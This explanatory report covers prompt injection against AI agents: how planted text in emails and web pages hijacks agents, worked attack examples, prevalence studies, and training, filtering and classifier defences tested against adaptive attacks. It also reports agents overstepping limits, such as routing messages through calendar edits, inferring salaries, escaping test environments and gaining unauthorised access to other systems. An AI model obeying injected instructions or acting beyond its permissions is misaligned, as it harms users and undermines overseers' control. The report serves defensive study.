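# Prompt-injection defences, human control and shared safety benchmarks for AI agents

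## How AI agents act and how prompt injection misdirects them

An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as email search, a web browser or a payment system. A couple of years ago, most people could use AI models only as chatbots, which answered questions. Agents now write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. They do this with their users' access permissions, so an agent working in someone's mailbox can often read and send whatever that person can.

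Much of what an agent reads during a task is untrusted content, such as emails, web pages and shared documents that neither the user nor the operator (the business that deploys the agent) wrote or vouched for. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

### The agent loop and its four layers

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model working in a self-directed loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. One example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding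 a nightly cap that the agent does not know, the agent might ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, then continue with a revised plan.

The software around the model, known as the harness, runs this loop. It combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far into one input for the model. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness passes the request on, adds the result to the record and gives the longer record back to the model. Anything a tool returns therefore becomes part of the input from which the model generates its next step.

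Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. Each contributes to what the agent can do and offers a way to control it. Training can make the model more likely to pause when a request is ambiguous. The harness might require the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The tools determine whether the agent can file a claim or only read the receipt, and the environment determines which files, websites and systems it can reach. A weakness in one component can undermine safeguards in another, so attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a poorly designed harness or an overly permissive tool.

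Rules in the harness take two forms that are easy to confuse. An operator can write "never submit expenses without confirmation" in the text the model reads, and the model will probably comply. A programmer can instead write code that blocks every submission until the user clicks a button. This code is a deterministic control, meaning that it works the same way whatever the model has read.

### Why planted instructions work

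In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the operator's rules. In an indirect one, the instructions arrive inside an email, a web page or a tool's output, so their author needs no access to the agent. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. The indirect kind matters most for agents, and the user typically never sees the injected text. The stakes are also higher than with chatbots because a manipulated agent takes a bad action rather than just producing a bad answer, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a submission to NIST.

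In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about the underlying weakness by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that security professionals have known about for nearly 30 years. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database may run the visitor's text as part of the command. Developers can fix this properly with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. The fix works because a database handles commands and data differently.

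A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every document as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and uses all of them to predict the next token. Developers can put markers around an email to label it as data, and can train the model to give priority to instructions outside the markers. But the markers are also tokens, and training only changes how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction. David C describes such measures as adding a distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be.

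David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to misuse them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that designers using a language model have to assume the confusion will sometimes happen and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the possible harm is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

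This argument rests on how current models work, and it does not prove that no future design could do better. Companies that sell agents accept much of it, even though they would gain from being able to claim the opposite. Anthropic told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from instructions hidden within it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one solves and moves on from.

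### A worked example: Bob's email

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Read Bob's email and send him the report he asks for." Bob's email asks for the quarterly sales report. Further down, a line asks for a salary file to go to an address outside the company. Somebody who has taken over Bob's account may have added that line, or it may sit in an older message quoted below his own. The user does not know that it is there. With no defences in place, the task could run like this:

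1. The model receives the user's request and plans to find the email, identify the report, locate it and send it.
2. The agent calls the email search tool. The harness adds the full text of Bob's email to the model's input, planted line included.
3. The model adjusts its plan in the light of the email. The request for the sales report and the request for the salary file stand in the same text and take the same form, and the model adds both to its list.
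4. The agent opens the two files. The user has permission to read both, so no access check fails.
5. The agent sends the report to Bob and the salary file to the outside address.
6. The agent tells the user that it has sent Bob his report, which is true.

The user could have made every one of these tool calls, and nobody broke into a system or stole a password. A log that records only whether each call had permission would show nothing unusual.

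Making the agent ignore all requests in emails would block the injection, but it would also break the legitimate task, because the user left Bob to choose the report. The agent therefore has to act on a request that an outsider wrote in untrusted content. It should use the email to identify the report, but not to decide other questions, such as which further files to send and to whom. That limit comes from the user's intent and can't be inferred from the email's grammar. It can be hard to find even when everyone is honest. For example, if Bob himself asks for a copy to go to his accountant, a human assistant would probably check with the user first.

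Other tasks are easier to protect. An agent that summarises a web page needs information from the page but never needs to carry out requests it finds there, so its developers can try to make it ignore them all. That rule would not work for delegated tasks like the one involving Bob, which are a large part of what people want agents for.

Defenders can interrupt the sequence at any of the four layers. The model might decline the planted request at step 3. An administrator could keep the salary file out of the agent's environment, or restrict the mail tool to approved recipients. The harness could hold the outgoing message until the user approves it.

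Longer tasks give an attacker more openings, because every document the agent reads and every tool it calls can bring in new text. Some of that text may outlast the task, since many agents save notes for later use, such as a user's preferences or a summary of a document. Anthropic warns that an attacker can plant misleading content, for example in an email, for an agent to save. The agent may then act on the false note long after the email is gone. Checks on incoming content would already have cleared the email, and a later check would find only the agent's own notes.

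### From blunt commands to social engineering

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting agents, which models would often follow without question. Newer models resist this better, and attackers have turned to social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible pretexts.

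OpenAI published an example of a 2025 attack that outside security researchers had reported to it. The attack is an email that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting, about restructuring materials the recipient had supposedly flagged. Some action items are ordinary office work, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. Another is to find an employee's full name and address in the mailbox. The email then claims that the recipient's AI assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles from approved compliance systems, and tells it to submit the name and address to one of these systems, at a public location given in the email.

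In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source that could supply information about a new-employee process. OpenAI gives this rate for that one request and does not state the number of attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often such emails succeed in general. The wording of the request probably mattered a lot, because the user had told the agent to consult every relevant source and the email offered what looked like one. As with Bob's email, the harmful step could look like part of the task.

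OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises users against very broad requests, such as asking an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because such requests make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. In its example, a user asks an agent to respond to the overnight emails, and one of those emails leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Specific requests make the attacker's work harder, though OpenAI does not claim that they prevent attacks.

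The shift also weakens any defence that looks for suspicious phrases. To recognise the 2025 email as an attack, a filter would have to determine that the compliance system was fake or that the meeting never took place. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### How common the attacks are

Two studies from April 2026 searched the public web for planted instructions. Both used Common Crawl, a web archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages.

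Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. The genuine cases included pranks, guidance on how AI systems should summarise a page, attempts to promote a business over its rivals, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data. Others tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases behind that percentage, so the absolute increase is unknown.

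*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the better source on scale, although its data is slightly older. It examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Further cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

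Very few of these injections resemble the attack on Bob's correspondent, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by demanding useless output such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Some injections fall into more than one group. Site operators had placed 78% of the total on their own sites, so the study mostly records a conflict between website owners and the companies whose software scrapes them.

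Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were asked to summarise the page. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the planted instruction in 8% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed-source models across all page formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, which suggests that recognising an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The models had no mailbox or payment tool to misuse, so these rates do not carry over to working agents.

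Both studies looked for familiar wording, such as variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions, so they could miss attacks like the email in OpenAI's example, whose published text contains no such wording. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 99% were blunt attempts to replace the model's task. Common Crawl also leaves out private mailboxes and most social media. The web counts are therefore lower bounds, and they are least informative about the more sophisticated attacks.

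There is less evidence of criminal use, but it has grown. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that most attackers still found phishing and ransomware more profitable, but expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable data. In April, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security firm Forcepoint had found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. However, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

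Attackers also plant instructions in the tools themselves, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a survey in which the vendor Ox Security found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. Security vendors have an interest in such findings, and a count of planted text does not measure how many agents acted on it. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* acknowledges that the most widely cited successful attacks are still research demonstrations.

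### Hijacked agents, misread requests and uninstructed actions

An agent can also do harm without being attacked, by misreading its user. Anthropic's submission to NIST describes an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.

An agent may also understand the goal but pursue it in a way nobody authorised. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access finds that it can relay a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. In a third, an agent that is not allowed to use the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters from shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. Anthropic argued that NIST's existing frameworks had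 no category for such cases because they assumed either an outside attacker or a person deliberately misusing the system.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean the advanced AI systems the guidance covers. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task's scope or ensures human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. Actions that result from prompt injection therefore count as instructed,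 according to a footnote, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

The salary file in the Bob example could leave the company through any of these failures:

| Failure | How the salary file gets out | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the agent | A planted line in Bob's email asks for the file | No, because an adversary directed the action |
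| The agent misreads its user | Bob asks for "the pay report", meaning a departmental summary, and the agent sends him individual salaries | Open to argument: nobody asked for this file, but the agent was trying to follow its instructions |
| The agent takes uninstructed actions | The mail system blocks the sales report, and the agent puts the whole folder on a public file-sharing site | Yes, if the action is significant, because the agent bypassed a control |

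In 2026, AI laboratories had cases of agents taking actions they had not been instructed to take. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* recounts that in July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and accessed parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

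The cause of a failure determines which defences can help. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not prevent the failures involving the misread request or the file-sharing site, because neither involves planted text. A rule that stops salary files from leaving the company would work in all three cases if it covered every route out, not just email.

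## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injected instructions

In the example of Bob's email, the hijack began when the model added a planted request to its plan. Developers can train a model to ignore such requests. They can also surround it with filters that mark, block or rewrite suspicious text. These defences make a hijack less likely, but none rules it out.

Estimates of how well these defences work depend heavily on the kind of attack used to test them. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defence or model, usually over many attempts. A defence can stop nearly every static attack and still fail against most adaptive ones.

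### Priority rules for system, user and tool text

The harness gives each piece of text a role before passing it to the model. The operator's instructions go into a system message, the user's request into a user message, and the results of tool calls into a tool message. Under a scheme that OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to favour instructions from more trusted sources. The operator's instructions rank first, then the user's request, then tool results, which the model should treat as information and not as orders.

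In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) explain that the harness passes a list of roles and texts to a software library, which adds special tokens to mark where each message to the model begins and ends. A well-written library prevents an email from closing its own message and opening another with higher priority. But the email can still include text that looks like one of these boundaries, and the model may treat it as real.

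The roles only help if the model has learned to act on them, and this learning is imperfect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Five static attacks hijacked the model in 47% of attacked tasks on average. The paper did not test a version of the model without this training, so it does not show how much the hierarchy helped.

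### Preference training on injected examples

One way to teach the distinction is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *SecAlign* (2024) applied this to prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta and UC Berkeley, later revised the method. They build most of their training examples as follows:

1. Take an instruction and its data from a general-purpose dataset, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
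2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. Give the model the original request with clean data, and record its answer as the preferred one.
4. Give the model the inserted question on its own, and record its answer as the rejected one.

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(p) / π₀(p) ) − log( π(r) / π₀(r) ) ] )

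Here p is the preferred answer and r is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer after reading the injected input, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model, compared with the original, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

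The resistance carries over to agents, even though none of these examples involves an agent using tools. After Chen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 1.9% of attacked tasks, down from 14.7%.

The earlier version of the method always inserted the extra instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's own request. For example, when a simulated user asked for a rent payment to be adjusted in line with a landlord's notice, the model returned an empty answer. The model trained this way completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data, the figure rose to 84.5%.

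The source of the recorded answers also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on GPT-5's answers instead of its own, static attacks succeeded in 7.7% of attacked AgentDojo tasks. On another agent benchmark, the attacks succeeded in 28.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% when the model was trained on its own answers. They think that training on another model's answers partly teaches the model to copy a different style, which interferes with learning to resist attacks.

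The revised method's effect on utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, is less clear. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, fewer than the trained version. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also measured a gain for this model, from 57% to 73%. But He and colleagues found a loss for the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, from 40% to 30%. A developer who adopts the method would therefore need to measure its effect on their own model. *SecAlign* also states that the method is not a standalone solution to prompt injection.

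### Training against an automated attacker

Meta trains on simple injections written in advance. Google and OpenAI instead train on attacks that have already succeeded against their own models, a method called adversarial training.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5. The team first created varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private information. They then used automated attacks to generate thousands of planted texts that made the model follow malicious commands, such as leaking this information. To get correct responses, which completed the user's task and ignored the planted text, the team gave the model an extra warning not to expose private information. They used a classifier to discard any response that still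 followed the attack.

Gemini 2.5 learned to imitate the correct responses. Google combined this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. The team then ran new adaptive attacks, using planted text meant to make the model send out a user's passport number. The strongest attack succeeded in 99.8% of email test cases on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. In calendar cases, which the team had left out of the training data, its success rate only fell from 100% to 94.6%. The success rate of another attack, which produces random-looking text, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar cases. Across three attacks and both tools, the average fall was about 47 percentage points.

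Shi and colleagues also ran a static test, using 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team writes that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. They also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the benefit of the training, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

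OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that searches for injections against the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser and learns from its successes and failures. The attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

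In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and in December 2025 it released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the training, or say exactly what it rewards the agent for.

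He and colleagues spell out a common reward. The agent scores 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore gains nothing by refusing to act, but stopping too early and being hijacked both score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. After this kind of training on one set of attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 30% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, down from 40%. Training the same model to imitate recorded correct actions reduced the figure to 15%.

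### Why a larger collection of attacks can give a weaker defence

He et al. tested whether training a model on more successful attacks makes it harder to hijack. They used two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. PISmith also produced more successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, though the gap was narrower.

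The researchers trained each model on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. They then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, one static and two adaptive. The table gives the worst case, the share of the 40 tasks hijacked by whichever attack succeeded most often.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
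|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is big. The others amount to one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose 40 tasks that static attacks had already hijacked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

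He and colleagues think the main problem was that the attacks lacked variety. Once an attack generator finds a trick that works, it can collect rewards by repeating the trick in new words, so thousands of attacks may exploit only a few weaknesses. To check this, they used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack and built a dictionary of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well this dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training.

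Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack generator an extra reward for successful attacks that the dictionary explains poorly. Its score reached about 0.6. It also produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the strongest defence in all four setups. In the setup with the big difference, the worst case fell to 20%. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but the number of attacks is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from them. The researchers have not checked the strategy scores against human judgements, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

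During training, PIPETTE also makes the agent check before each action whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether its planned action serves a goal that the user authorised. Tool results may supply information for that goal but cannot set a new one. The system also rewards each token that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of clean tasks, compared with 62% before.

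### Marking and cleaning untrusted text

Retraining is slow and requires access to the model's weights, so developers who build on someone else's model often start by changing the text it receives.

Spotlighting places special markers throughout the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In tests by He and colleagues, both methods lowered Qwen3-4B's utility by only a few points. Static attacks on AgentDojo hijacked this model in 33% of attacked tasks on average without a defence, 29% with spotlighting and 17% with sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference to an attack that imitates the boundaries between messages.

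The position of a defensive prompt seems to matter. Shi and colleagues found that a description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved text, gave Gemini 2.0 little protection. A warning against exposing private information, placed after the text, worked much better. It held the success rate of their strongest adaptive attack to 10.8% in the calendar scenario, and to 6.2% when combined with the newly trained Gemini 2.5. However, a blanket warning could interfere when users want an agent to share private information with people they trust.

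Cleaning changes the untrusted text before the model reads it. Shi and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the retrieved text, because attacks might depend on their exact wording. This helped only marginally, even against static attacks. An attack that reads like an ordinary business request may keep its meaning when paraphrased.

A cleaner could instead delete only the sentences that look like instructions, but in Bob's email it would delete the request for the sales report along with the one for the salary file.

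### Classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations

A classifier is a model that sorts text or behaviour into categories, here safe and suspicious. Developers can place one at several points in the agent loop.

Input classifiers read emails, web pages and tool results before the agent does. Most that Nasr and colleagues examined are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. They are easy to add because the agent's own model stays the same, and developers can update them quickly. OpenAI says it runs AI monitors alongside its safety training because this speed helps it block newly discovered attacks.

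Output classifiers check what the agent says or tries to do. In one version that Shi and colleagues tested, a separate model receives only the user's request and the agent's response, and judges whether the response plausibly follows from the request. Because it doesn't receive the untrusted text, an attacker cannot address it directly. In the Bob example, it might well flag an email to an outside address that nobody had asked for. But it would lack the information to tell which report Bob wanted, so it would have to accept any reasonable choice. The classifiers in this study had middling success even against static attacks.

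A related method called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text, not the user. The second run slows the agent down. MELON can also block legitimate calls that depend on what the agent has read, which delegated tasks often require.

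Classifiers on internal activations use the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Following a planted instruction may leave a recognisable pattern in these numbers even when the wording looks harmless. One method, Attention Tracker, measures how much weight the model gives to the original instruction while it reads the data, and treats a sharp drop as a warning. Shi and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller open models. These methods need access to the model's internal activations, so they suit companies that run their own models better than customers who reach a model over the internet.

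A classifier's usefulness also depends on what happens after it flags a document. In the tests by He and colleagues, the detectors discarded the whole flagged document, including the information the agent needed for its task. Under the attack that imitates message boundaries, Qwen3-4B protected by a classifier called PromptGuard was hijacked in 0.24% of attacked tasks but completed only 16% of the users' tasks. The PIPETTE-trained agent was hijacked in 1.43% of attacked tasks and completed 58% of the users' tasks.

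### Why most alarms can be false

Genuine attacks are rare, which makes even an accurate filter hard to use. Suppose that a company's agents read 1,000,000 emails and that 100 of them carry injections. The company's filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with injections | 99 | 1 | 100 |
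| Harmless emails | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. This is called the base-rate problem, because the share of real alarms depends on how common attacks are as well as on the filter's accuracy. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 10,000. The share would be even lower than 1% if attacks were as rare as on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages per million.

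The filter in this example is still useful, since 99 of the 100 attacks no longer reach the agent unnoticed, but it also flags 9,999 harmless messages. Blocking every flagged message would make the agent miss legitimate work, and people asked to review them would find an attack about once in every hundred alarms. A milder response, such as temporarily stopping the agent from sending anything outside the company, would make false alarms easier to tolerate.

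The figures in the example may also overstate how well filters work. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that detects unusual wording, set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, which they already considered high. Their best static attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A stricter filter would flag more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues found that two of the detectors they tested cut utility from 74% to 39% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent.

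### How twelve defences fared against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in 2025. Three rely on added instructions or markers, three on training, four on separate classifiers, and two on information hidden from the attacker. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce harmful content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

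The researchers attacked each defence with methods that learned from its responses, and in many cases also ran a contest for human attackers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against the version of Meta-SecAlign they tested, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 2% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. They also found attacks that bypassed several classifiers used together.

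The next table shows results for seven defences that can be added to any model. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and allowed the adaptive search up to 800 attempts per scenario. The percentages are the shares of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
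|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why static tests can mislead. With no defence in place, the static attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search hijacked the model in three-quarters of the scenarios. A vendor could therefore have added any product on this list and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero on the static test.

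Some defences, notably spotlighting and PIGuard, do appear to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget could overcome them, and their human contest supports this. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every one. More than 500 people competed in the contest as a whole, for $20,000 in prizes.

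The study tested whether these defences can be broken, not how often that would happen in practice. Its attackers had ample computing power and could see how the system responded to each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no such feedback, although they could practise on their own copy of the same product. The researchers also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those would fail by design in most of the scenarios.

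A published success rate close to zero therefore means little unless the developer also reports whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had and whether they knew about the defence. The unit of measurement matters too. In the human contest, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, but that is a rate per submission, and people could keep trying. Even a strong test that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists.

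Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives buyers similar advice based on the PIPETTE results. It suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, how the agent performed against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its task.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers who cannot promise to stop every attack still see value in making attacks harder. OpenAI aims to make them increasingly difficult and costly, and Shi and colleagues argue for the same goal at Google. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers help block unsophisticated attacks.

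This argument is reasonable for ordinary attackers. Nearly all of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were blunt attempts to replace the model's task, which well-trained models and simple filters often stop. The argument is weaker for a determined attacker, because the added effort or expense can be small. Google's researchers spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, the defence that held up best. The effort per victim also falls if the same text works on many victims. Quick updates help by shortening the time in which an attack can be reused.

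Later tests of newer models are more encouraging, but they used weaker attackers. He and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks, with about 250 attempts per task, on the 40 hard tasks from their main experiment. The more effective of the two gave these results:

| Model | Hijacked without added training | Hijacked with an earlier training method | Hijacked with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
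| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5%, with its built-in instruction hierarchy | Not tested | 10.0% |

Meta-SecAlign's 12.5% here and its 96% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues can both be right, because the tests differed. He and colleagues used the smaller version of the model, which was hard to hijack even without a defence, and their attacks relied on a model with only 4 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowed more than three times as many attempts. Nobody has yet shown how PIPETTE would perform against an attacker of that strength, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might raise the attack success rate against it. They also tested only models small enough for researchers to retrain. For the largest commercial models, the main evidence is the attack success rates that developers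 publish in their own system cards.

Whether a 5% or 10% attack success rate is acceptable depends on what a hijacked agent can do. It may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for someone to check, but probably not for one that can send salary files to any address without asking.

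## Tracking where data came from and limiting what it can trigger

Training and filtering make it less likely that a planted instruction fools the model. Other designs use ordinary software to limit what such an instruction can do when one fools the model anyway. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes the principle behind these designs in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action, such as sending data or moving money.

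Taken literally, this principle would stop the agent from sending Bob his sales report, because Bob's email determines what the agent sends. Designers have therefore looked for ways to let untrusted content supply some details of an action but not others.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, such as emails and web pages.

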